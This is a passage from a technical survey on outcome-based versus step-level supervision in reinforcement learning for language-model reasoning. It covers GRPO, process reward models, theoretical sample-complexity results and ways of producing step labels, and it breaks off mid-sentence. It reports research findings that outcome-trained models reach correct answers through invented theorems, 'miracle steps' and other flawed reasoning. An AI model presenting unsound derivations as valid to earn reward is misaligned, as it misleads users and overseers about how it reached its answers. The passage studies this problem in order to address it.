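On-policy distillation also scores every token, but it scores the model's own attempts. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines (2025), gives an example in which a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. Scoring with the teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text. Checking against an answer key would have caught only the wrong final answer.

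To measure the benefit of the denser signal, Thinking Machines trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The student matched the teacher in under 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and needed 50 to 100 times less computing power. Some of this reduction came from shorter attempts and smaller batches, which work better with distillation than with reinforcement learning.

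This experiment measures how much training it takes to copy a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found. Thinking Machines also distinguishes copying a strategy from finding one, and describes reinforcement learning as using most of its compute on search. The comparison shows that a single verdict per attempt is a slow way to transmit a known solution, but not that a dense signal would have found that solution ten times faster without a teacher who knew it. A dense signal can also do harm, and *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, by Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, starts from the observation that it remains unclear when a teacher's token-level signal helps and when it hurts.

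### Few bits about the right thing

Reinforcement learning works even though verdicts contain so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that strong gains can appear within ten training steps. It argues that pretraining provides many bits about predicting text, most of them irrelevant to any given task, while a verdict is entirely about success at the task. Patel similarly concedes that the bits from reinforcement learning are fewer but more valuable.

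The essay is explicitly speculative. Its evidence for this is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning has a loss on every token. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is which attempts passed. Fine-tuning on successes therefore uses no more outside information than reinforcement learning, and it ignores the failures.

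Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They reason that k attempts at a problem supply at most k · H(p) useful bits, but that repeated sampling separates these bits from the noise, because features that affect the reward stay correlated with it while the rest average out. A written demonstration has no reward to separate the method from the author's phrasing, so a model that imitates it must learn both. If so, reinforcement learning should need fewer trainable parameters than imitation.

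The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school arithmetic problems while changing only 13 parameters. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning and to 83% with imitation. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. In another experiment, the same model scored 88.2% on this benchmark before any training, so part of the 15-point gain from reinforcement learning may come from learning how to present answers. Reinforcement learning still did better than imitation, but this was with a model that could already solve most of the problems.

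The 2026 essay accepts that reinforcement learning can make only changes that need few bits of information, and that earlier training must first bring the model to a reasonable success rate. So the reply explains why a little information can be enough for a capable model, but it does not help with problems where every attempt fails.

### Wrong steps that earn a reward

A verdict can also reinforce errors. If the variant of the algebra example with two canceling errors were the only success among four attempts, GRPO would give both false lines an advantage of 1.73.

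In the long run, training reinforces a bad step if attempts that contain it succeed more often than attempts overall. Let p be the success rate of all attempts at a problem, and q the success rate of those that contain the step. For attempts with the step, the reward minus the baseline averages q − p. An arithmetic slip usually makes success less likely, so training discourages it. But if careful derivations succeed 5% of the time and a jump to a half-remembered answer succeeds 30% of the time, training encourages the jump.

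Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first systematic comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. Working at DeepMind, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in these ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) imitated the dataset's human solutions, which the researchers counted as process supervision.
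- Final-answer RL sampled 96 attempts per problem, fine-tuned the model on attempts with correct answers, and repeated the cycle. In the "few-shot" version, the model saw only five worked examples, in its prompt.
- An outcome reward model (ORM) learned to predict after each step whether the final answer would be correct. ORM-RL trained on the attempts it scored highest.
- A PRM learned from human judgments of whether the steps so far were correct. PRM-RL built solutions by choosing the best of 96 candidates for each next step.

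For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. Raters then checked the steps in each system's solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. In the table, the low end of each range counts errors that both raters reported, and the high end counts errors that at least one reported.

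| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Majority | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| SFT | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
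| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| SFT + ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| SFT + PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Training with outcome supervision led to wrong final answers on 23.5% of problems, close to the 22.3% for imitation, and needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning was worse. It contained errors in 19.8% of the cases where the final answer was correct, compared with 11.4% for imitation. In one problem, a man uses 6 face masks a day and the model has to work out how many he uses in two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

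The paper concludes that low reasoning error requires process feedback or a reward model that emulates it. The second option matters because the ORM was trained only on final-answer labels, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. Recognizing a bad step was apparently easier for it than working out the answer. Training with the ORM led to a reasoning error rate of 3.4%, about the same as the 3.8% from training with the PRM.

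Uesato and colleagues also write that every model trained directly on final answers had a high reasoning error, at least 12.4%. But one of their models, which had imitated human solutions before final-answer RL and used an ORM to choose its answers, had an error of 3.7%. So the claim holds only for models that had not learned from the human solutions. The raters also disagreed enough that the ranges for 19.8% and 11.4% overlap. The researchers expected outcomes and sound steps to agree more often in mathematics than elsewhere, because a mistake in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

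### Flawed solutions in newer models

The gap between answers and reasoning can be much wider on harder problems. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven experts grade models' solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The results for problems with a definite final answer were as follows.

| Model | Correct final answers | Fully correct solutions among these |
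|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The nonzero percentages equal one in seven and one in eight, so they probably rest on one or two solutions each. The comparison also depends on what an olympiad problem requires. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find every function f that satisfies f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tried simple forms, found that f(x) = kx works, and stopped. The answer is correct, but most of the problem is proving that no other function works, which an answer key can't check.

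The most common fallacy in four of the five models was inventing a false fact or theorem. Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that rewards for final answers encourage this, but they did not compare models trained with and without such rewards. The graded models all date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are out of date. By October 2025, Ord was already citing success at the Olympiad as an achievement of reinforcement learning.

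*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found flawed solutions with correct answers across many models, datasets and sampling methods. It warns that a model trained on its own correct answers may appear to learn sound reasoning when it doesn't.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took flawed solutions from a small Qwen model trained on outcomes and sorted them into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 cases were "miracle steps", in which a confused derivation suddenly produces the right expression. Strict and lenient graders would probably agree about the miracle steps but not about every unchecked division, so any overall error rate depends on the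 grading standard.

Memorization may explain some of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the model answer without reasoning, its 64 most likely answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The candidates were not just common numbers, but allowing 64 guesses makes this a lenient test. The researchers call memorization a likely contributor, but not the only one.

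They also tested larger models on 32 questions for which all of the small model's correct answers had come from flawed reasoning. Flaws appeared in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct solutions, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to expose the problem, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that larger models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning.

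Some developers now grade the argument itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training Nemotron models for olympiad mathematics, uses a grading prompt with the contest's scale of 0 to 7. The judge may not accept a correct final answer in place of checking the argument, and must state exactly what fails before deducting points. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the full reward only when the answer is correct and every step passes a formal prover.

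### Better reasoning or only better answers?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to reason or mainly makes them produce answers they could already reach. Patel thinks the second view follows naturally from how little information a verdict on the final answer provides, since there would be nothing to reinforce if the original model almost never succeeded. A common test gives a model many attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With enough attempts, however, the test also counts lucky guesses as solutions.

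Mang and colleagues tested an outcome-trained model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems. When they also required sound reasoning, the figure dropped to 26.7%, and it had largely stopped rising after about 64 attempts. Counting only right answers therefore greatly overstates what this model can do. Determining whether training improved its reasoning requires the same strict count before and after training.

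The results of Uesato and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how final-answer RL changed the share of sound solutions, meaning those with a correct answer and no wrong step. Before training, the few-shot model answered 58.5% of problems correctly, so at most 58.5% of its solutions were sound. After training, it answered 76.5% correctly, and by the average rating 80.2% of those solutions had no wrong step, so 61.4% of all its solutions were sound. By that rating, the share rose by at least about 3 points. By the strictest rating, only 52% were sound after training, so the share could have risen or fallen.

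For the model that had first imitated human solutions, final-answer RL raised correct answers from 77.7% to 79.8% and sound solutions from about 69% to 70%. The gain in sound solutions is well within the raters' disagreement. On this evidence, final-answer RL probably improved reasoning in a model that started with little training, but it also produced many right answers that the model had not properly derived.

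## Can outcomes alone teach every step in principle?

Disappointing results with outcome supervision could come from a particular algorithm rather than from the feedback itself. To tell which, theorists ask how many graded attempts any learner would need. They usually consider the number manageable if it grows polynomially with the number of steps H, as H³ does, and impractical if it grows exponentially, as 2^H does. Some proofs about outcome supervision give polynomial growth and others give exponential growth. These results are compatible because they differ in what counts as a state and in what the learner must find out.

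### Recovering step rewards from totals

The main positive result comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025). In its model, a trajectory passes through states s_1, …, s_H. In each state s_h, a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, picks an action a_h that earns a hidden reward r*(s_h, a_h). The learner has a fixed dataset of n trajectories, each labeled only with its total reward R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

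The learner starts with a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose sums best match the observed totals:

r̂ = argmin_{r ∈ 𝓡} Σ_{(τ, R)} (r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)².

It does this with half of the data. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

Different step rewards can have the same totals. For example, adding 0.1 to every reward at step 1 and subtracting 0.1 from every reward at step 2 changes no total. This error is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is best. Errors are dangerous when they cancel on the trajectories in the data but not on those a new policy produces.

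Jia and colleagues prove that recurring states limit this danger. Suppose several beginnings lead to the same state, and several endings follow it. If the errors cancel in every combination of beginning and ending, then every beginning must have the same error, and every ending the opposite error. So the errors still cancel when a new policy combines the same beginnings and endings in different proportions.

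The guarantee depends on how far the new policy π departs from the policy π_off that produced the data. Let d^π(s, a) be the probability that π reaches state s and takes action a there. State-action coverage is the largest ratio

C_sa = max_{h, s_h, a_h} d^π(s_h, a_h) / d^{π_off}(s_h, a_h).

If a good solver makes a certain substitution in 40% of attempts and the data contain it in 2%, the ratio for that choice is 20. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recovered rewards satisfy

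|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^{3/2} √(C_sa · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n),

where J(π) is the true average reward of π, J_r̂(π) is the average according to r̂, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes about H³ · C_sa · log(|𝓡|/δ) / ε² trajectories.

Earlier analyses often required the data to cover whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering individual state-action pairs. Suppose each step offers two choices, and π always makes the same one, while the choices in the data are random. Over 50 steps, π's trajectory has probability 1 under π and 2^−50 under the data distribution, a ratio of about 10^15. But if earlier choices don't affect which state comes next, the ratio for each state-action pair π uses is only 2.

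A polynomial factor can still be very large. Jia and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm to total rewards. With both versions on the same scale, the adapted version's guarantee requires H³ times as many trajectories, where H is the number of steps, or 125,000 times as many for 50 steps. This compares two upper bounds, so the real gap may be smaller, and the researchers leave its size as an open question.

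It is also uncertain whether the theorem applies to language models. If the state is the text so far, the last state contains the entire trajectory, so state-action coverage is no easier to achieve than trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as an action. To benefit from the theorem, a learner would need something like the map φ from texts to semantic states.

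### Advantages as step rewards

A learner that can run new attempts from the middle of a solution can also use advantages as step rewards. For a policy μ, V^μ(s) is the average reward still to come from state s, and Q^μ(s, a) is that average after taking action a in s and then following μ. The advantage of the step is A^μ = Q^μ − V^μ. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy μ, even a poor one, is a valid step reward. For every policy π, the expected sum of the advantages along its trajectory equals J(π) − J(μ), where J is a policy's expected total reward. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the largest expected sum of advantages is also the best one by the original reward.

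The Q-function doesn't have this property. In the researchers' two-step counterexample, the first action leads to state b or state c and earns nothing. At b, the second action earns 1 or 0, and at c it earns 2/3 or 1/2. The policy μ goes to b and would take the worse action in either state. Under μ, going to b is therefore worth 0 and going to c is worth 1/2. The table gives the totals for a new policy that takes the better second action.

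| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of Q-values goes through c and loses 1/3. The sum counts some of the reward at c twice, once as an expectation at the first step and again when it arrives. The advantage avoids this double counting by subtracting the reward expected under μ from each state.

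This theorem identifies a suitable signal, but estimating an advantage takes many finished attempts from the same point. The advantage also measures whether a step improves μ's chances, not whether the step is valid, so a jump to a partly memorized answer can still have a positive advantage.

### Exploring with outcomes alone

Jia and colleagues assume that the data already exist, but a model in reinforcement learning generates its own. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to this case. It replaces C_sa with coverability, C_cov, which is the same ratio under the best possible choice of data. Its algorithm needs about C_cov · d · H³ / ε² attempts, where d measures the complexity of the candidate functions. This is only about H times the number needed by a comparable algorithm with step rewards.

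For raw text, C_cov can be very large. If a model chooses between two real options at each of 50 steps, and every text counts as its own state, there are 2^50 possible final texts. No dataset can give all of them a probability above 2^−50, so C_cov is at least 2^50 unless the learner can rule out most of the texts in advance. Pretraining probably helps by making most continuations very improbable.

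The regression on totals also needs changing before a learner can use it to explore. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first step earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for action 1 or 0.19 for action 2. A rival hypothesis is that the first step earns nothing and the second earns 0.38 for action 1 or 0.39 for action 2. Both hypotheses predict a total of 0.39 after action 2. A learner that adopts the rival hypothesis therefore keeps choosing action 2 and never tries action 1, whose total of 0.40 would refute it. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by fitting rewards and values together and favoring combinations that predict a high reward.

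The same paper proves that step rewards can be exponentially better. In its construction, the learner picks a vector a from a large set of unit vectors in d dimensions, one of which is a hidden target v. The rewards for the two steps are

r_1 = (1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + bonus) / 3 and r_2 = (1 − ⟨a, v⟩) / 3,

where ⟨a, v⟩ measures how similar a is to the target, and the bonus is zero unless a = v. In the total, the similarity cancels. Every wrong guess has an expected total of 2/3, so a learner that sees only totals has to search a set whose size grows exponentially with d. The second reward on its own shows how close the guess was, and with it the learner needs a number of attempts that grows only as d².

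This is consistent with the positive result, because C_cov is also exponential in this problem. The problem has only two steps, so its length isn't what makes it hard. The exact cancellation is artificial, but hard mathematics problems are similar in that progress toward a solution often doesn't change the verdict until the solution is complete.

### How a signal fades

Emadi argues that length itself creates an exponential barrier. Consider two hypotheses about step t, that it was valid and that it was faulty. They imply different probability distributions P and Q over the semantic state Z_t, and Emadi measures the difference by

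Δ² = Σ_z (P(z) − Q(z))² / Q(z).

The remaining steps work the same way under both hypotheses. If different states can lead to the same next state, each step makes the two distributions more alike. Let η be the largest fraction of the difference that can remain after one step. A difference of Δ² at step t then leaves a difference of at most η^(H−t) · Δ² in the outcome, H − t steps later.

For example, suppose a solution is either sound or broken, and each step switches it from one to the other with probability p. Then η = (1 − 2p)², or 0.81 if p is 5%. A solution that is sound 50 steps before the end finishes sound 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for one that is broken at that point, so the outcome is almost useless for telling them apart.

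With n independent outcomes, the combined evidence is roughly n times the difference in one outcome. Emadi proves that a reliable test needs this product to reach about 1, which limits how far back the test can reach:

n · η^(H−t) · Δ² ≥ 1

(H − t) · ln(1/η) ≤ ln(n · Δ²)

H − t ≤ ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η).

The right-hand side of the last line is the critical horizon. The exact formula has a small extra term for the accepted error rate. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, the numerator is ln(100,000) ≈ 11.51. The horizon is then 11.51/0.105 ≈ 110 steps if η is 0.9, and 11.51/0.357 ≈ 32 steps if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only 6.6 steps when η is 0.9 and 1.9 steps when it is 0.7.

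These horizons are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. Emadi tests the decay formula on artificial ten-state chains built to have a known η, and chooses the starting distributions so that the bound holds with equality. The nearly perfect match therefore tests the algebra but doesn't show whether reasoning behaves this way. The 0.7 for reasoning comes from a made-up table of transitions in which a "fatal error" returns to "on track" 10% of the time.

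Emadi links η to sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a very high temperature, every state could lead to the same mixture of next states, and η would be 0. At a very low temperature, each state could have its own fixed successor, and η would be 1. The paper proves both results under idealized conditions but doesn't measure η at temperatures in between.

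### Rollouts and checkpoints

An obvious response to a weak signal is to sample more rollouts of the same problem, as GRPO does. Emadi's formula for the value of W rollouts is

W_eff = W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. As W grows, W_eff approaches 1/ρ. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and 16 rollouts were worth only 2.2 independent ones. That is slightly above the theoretical ceiling of 2.0, so the measurement contains some noise.

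The correlation in this result probably comes from pooling easy and hard problems. One successful attempt suggests that the problem is easy, which makes success in another attempt more likely. So 16 attempts at one problem are a poor substitute for 16 different problems when estimating average performance. But if a fixed model samples its attempts at a fixed problem independently, their outcomes are uncorrelated, and all 16 rollouts count fully toward estimating the success rate on that problem. GRPO's baseline is specific to a problem, so this correlation doesn't affect it.

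Even fully independent rollouts would not remove the barrier, though, because they multiply n, and the horizon grows only with the logarithm of n. Having 16 times as many outcomes extends the horizon by 26 steps when η is 0.9 and by about 8 when it is 0.7.

A checkpoint shortens the path from a step to the test that judges it. If a checker examines the state at step u, evidence about step t has to survive only u − t steps, instead of the H − t steps to the end. The hardest step to judge is the one furthest from its next checkpoint. If every step blurs the state equally, equal spacing is best, and m checkpoints reduce the longest gap to H/(m + 1), rounded up. A 300-step solution therefore needs at least two checkpoints if the horizon is 110 steps and at least nine if it is 32. These are minimums because a test must fail beyond the horizon but may also fail within it.

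When some steps blur the state more than others, Emadi places each checkpoint as late as possible without letting the accumulated loss, the sum of ln(1/η) over the steps, exceed ln(n · Δ²). In an example with 50 stages, η is 0.6 for the first 11 and 0.95 for the rest. The first 11 stages use up almost all of the allowed loss, so the only checkpoint needed comes after stage 16. A checker that makes mistakes acts like one more blurring step, so it can cover fewer steps.

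On this analysis, the number of checkpoints must grow at least as fast as H/log H, where H is the length of the solution, to keep the required number of trajectories from growing exponentially. A fixed number of checks per solution would therefore eventually fail as solutions get longer.

### Where the two analyses part

Emadi's bound covers tests that use only the list of outcomes, but the learner also sees the full trajectories. These help if it can recognize recurring states. In the sound-or-broken example, the learner can discover from final states which of the two is better, and can observe that each step preserves the current state 95% of the time. Together, these facts imply that the better state is also preferable 50 steps before the end, although confirming this directly from outcomes would take tens of thousands of attempts. The learner has to be able to tell the two states apart,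 but doesn't have to know in advance which is sound.

This is also a reason to doubt Emadi's explanation of a finding in VinePPO. The paper reports that value functions trained on outcomes often make nearly constant predictions for early steps, and Emadi calls such predictions statistically optimal under the model's assumptions. However, a value function reads the text of the attempt, so it has more information than a list of outcomes provides.

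A faded signal may also not be worth recovering. If an early state changes the final success rate by half a percentage point, a learner that ignores it loses at most that much. Jia and colleagues guarantee a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, so the learner can overlook such small effects. Emadi, by contrast, requires the learner to judge the step itself correctly.

Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage, and argues that deep reasoning falls outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with length. Blurring alone doesn't cause this growth. In Emadi's ten-state chains, the uniform distribution gives every state a probability of 1/10, so no policy can visit a state more than ten times as often as the uniform distribution does. Merging states weakens the signal, but it also makes states recur, which the regression on totals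 requires.

Permanent errors do make coverage grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose each step breaks a sound solution with probability 5%, nothing ever repairs it, and only sound solutions reach the right answer. A solution that is sound 50 steps before the end then succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or 7.7%. A perfect solver would always finish sound, so the coverage ratio over those 50 steps is 1/0.077 ≈ 13. Over 200 steps, the ratio is about 28,500. Emadi's formula fits this chain too, with η = 0.95.

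Feedback on steps would not by itself remove this ratio. The standard guarantees for learning from step rewards also contain C_sa, because a dataset with few sound late states contains little information about them, however it is labeled. Step labels help by making failed attempts more informative. If an attempt breaks at step 120, step labels show that the first 119 steps were valid, and a model can use this to improve its early steps and reach further in the next round. With outcomes alone, that attempt is only one of about 28,500 failures. A success does show that all 200 steps were valid, at least in this idealized chain, where no answer is right by luck.

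The critical horizon also changes as the model improves. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, a solution that is correct with 50 steps left succeeds 60.5% of the time instead of 7.7%. The horizon is therefore specific to a model and a task, and a model that starts out competent may be able to learn from outcomes where a weaker one cannot.

The two analyses also combine steps differently. Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the step rewards, while Emadi defines success as the product of the steps' validity, which equals 1 only if every step is valid. If each step has a 99% chance of being valid, a 100-step solution has 99 valid steps on average, but only 37% of solutions are valid throughout. A 0-or-1 outcome can still fit the additive model if the last step earns 1 when the final state is correct and all other steps earn zero.

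But then the regression may recover exactly those rewards, which are zero everywhere except at the end. These rewards are enough to define the best policy but contain no information about which step was invalid. So even where the positive theorem applies, it guarantees a good policy but not a correct label for every step.

### An estimate of the gap

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, proposes a much smaller gap than Emadi's. According to the thesis, a learner that has to produce a verifier for whole reasoning chains needs n/ln n times as many examples when it learns from final answers as when it learns from step labels, where n is the number of steps. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and about 22 for 100. This gap applies if different solvers can produce the same distribution of answers through different intermediate steps. Otherwise,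 the two kinds of supervision need similar numbers of examples.

Guo points out that this is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues, which allows for polynomial gaps and concerns policies rather than verifiers. The derivation of the n/ln n ratio is less convincing. After T examples, the theorem's upper bound on the error with step labels is d · n · ln(T/n) / T, and its lower bound with outcomes is d · n · ln(T) / T, where d measures how varied the solvers are. Both bounds contain the factor d · n, so with many examples their ratio is close to 1 rather than n/ln n.

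In an experiment with MATH problems, Guo measured a ratio of 4.8. The formula gives 5.4 for the average length of 14.3 steps, or about 4.1 after correcting for wrong labels. This is evidence that step labels saved a good deal of data in that setting, but one ratio at one average length can't show how the saving grows with length. Guo also concedes that the absolute bounds are vacuous at practical sizes, because d is on the order of a billion for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

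### When the data suffice but training fails

All of these results concern the number of examples needed. They leave open whether a practical training method could extract what the examples contain. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) study a problem where it can't. The input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, whose positions the learner has to discover.

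Suppose the answer is the product of the values at positions 2, 5, 7 and 11 in a list of random 1s and −1s. A guess that uses only positions 2, 5 and 7 is almost right, but it matches the answer only half the time, which is no better than a random guess. Gradients also barely help to identify the right positions, because they are nearly identical for every possible set, and the differences shrink exponentially as the problem grows.

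Kim and Suzuki prove that when k grows in proportion to d, no method can learn the task from a polynomial number of queries to slightly inaccurate gradients of the final-answer loss. The proof assumes worst-case errors in the gradients, not ordinary rounding errors.

The task becomes easy if training also supervises the intermediate products. The solver can multiply values 2 and 5, then values 7 and 11, and then the two results, so each step requires finding only one pair. With 64 values and 32 hidden positions, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets but only 2,016 pairs of inputs. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer, a small version of the network behind current language models, can learn the procedure in one gradient update if it receives the correct earlier products at every step. If it must use its own products, it needs a number of updates that grows logarithmically,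 plus extra data to check whether its intermediate steps are sound.

The final answers contain enough information to identify the set. If we write +1 and −1 as 0 and 1, each example becomes a linear equation about which positions belong to the set. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds those positions from a number of examples proportional to d, in about d³ operations. The obstacle is specific to learning from averaged gradients, so a theorem that outcomes suffice statistically doesn't guarantee that gradient training can learn from them.

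The positive half of the result depends on a favorable design. Kim and Suzuki built the multiplication of two values into a fixed layer of the network, so the network only has to learn which positions to combine. Their supervision also provides the correct value at every step, which is much more information than a verdict of valid or invalid. Computing those values requires knowing the hidden positions in advance.

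## Where do step labels come from when no exact check exists?

Kim and Suzuki could supply the correct value at every step because they designed the task. Nobody has such values for an ordinary solution in prose, so developers get step labels in other ways. People can read the steps, the model can finish a partial solution many times, a scorer trained on final answers can divide its score among the steps, or another model can judge them. These labels have different meanings, since a person can judge whether a step is correct, while repeated completions measure how often the model reaches the right answer from that step.

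### Human judgment

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe how OpenAI collected about 80 times as many step labels as Uesato and colleagues had used. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. Labelers read each solution from the top and gave every step one of three labels:

- Neutral, if the step is correct and reasonable in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
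- Positive, if it also advances the solution.
- Negative, in all other cases.

The labelers knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, because seeing one might have biased them toward one route. In the main phase of the project, they stopped labeling at the first negative step. In the five-step attempt described earlier, they would mark steps 1 and 2 positive and step 3 negative, and leave steps 4 and 5 unlabeled. Compared with a verdict on the whole solution, such labels add only the location of the first error, if there is one.

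The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To choose most of these solutions, the researchers repeatedly retrained a PRM on the labels collected so far and looked for solutions that it rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They picked these because the PRM must have missed an error in each one. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

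Human labels come closest to measuring validity, but they don't measure it exactly. Under the labeling rule, a correct step is marked negative if its computation is hard to verify. Labelers also make mistakes. They could join the main phase if they agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

To compare the two kinds of supervision, the researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and an outcome reward model (ORM) on 100 solutions per problem, graded by final answer. The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct. When the PRM chose among 1,860 candidate solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM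 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%.

This comparison is uneven because the training sets differed in size and selection. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM instead of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Step labels worked better than final-answer labels at every dataset size. They also worked better than whole-solution labels that counted a solution as correct only if the large PRM accepted every step. So step labels help by showing where the error is, not only by catching correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

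The accuracies are dated, since current models solve far harder problems. The study also used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Finishing the solution many times

Human labeling is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the reader with a model that completes partial solutions. The procedure cuts a solution off after a step, samples N continuations and compares their final answers with the answer key. The step then gets one of two labels:

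- The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft label is the share of continuations that reach it.

Suppose the model continues the earlier attempt eight times from step 3, which contains the false equation 4y + 2 = 18. Two continuations reach y = 4 and x = 6. Three others get the same values, check them in the second equation, find 22 instead of 18 and correct the expansion. The last three ignore the false line and add the two given equations, which gives 4x = 20. Six of the eight continuations therefore end with the correct answer, x = 5. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75, although the step is wrong, because both labels measure the model's ability to recover from the error.

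The change in the success rate from one step to the next is more informative. If seven of eight continuations had succeeded from the end of step 2, the estimated rate would have dropped by 1/8 after step 3. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.19, so eight samples per step are too few to reliably detect a drop of this size.

Correct steps can also get wrong labels. If a problem is so hard that only 1% of continuations from a correct step succeed, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the step then gets a hard label of 0. Sampling more continuations reduces this error but increases the chance that a false step gets a 1. If the model recovers from a false step 20% of the time, the hard label is wrong 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% with eight.

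Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labeled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels from four continuations were right for 86% of the steps, but became less accurate with more continuations. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations increased, but the choice between hard and soft labels made little difference to the trained PRM. The 86% figure comes from school arithmetic and 2023 models. Models that check and correct their own work should produce more cases like the example.

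The labels were still useful for choosing answers. With 256 candidates per problem from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the PRM chose correctly on 47.0% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority vote. The rollout labels also worked better than PRM800K for the LLaMA models in the study. The researchers attribute this to two differences: their dataset was four times larger, and PRM800K's human labelers had read solutions from GPT-4, which didn't match those of the LLaMA models.

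Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use the same kind of sampling inside reinforcement learning. After each step of a training attempt, the current model writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the estimated value V̂ of that point. The advantage of the step from s_t to s_{t+1} is

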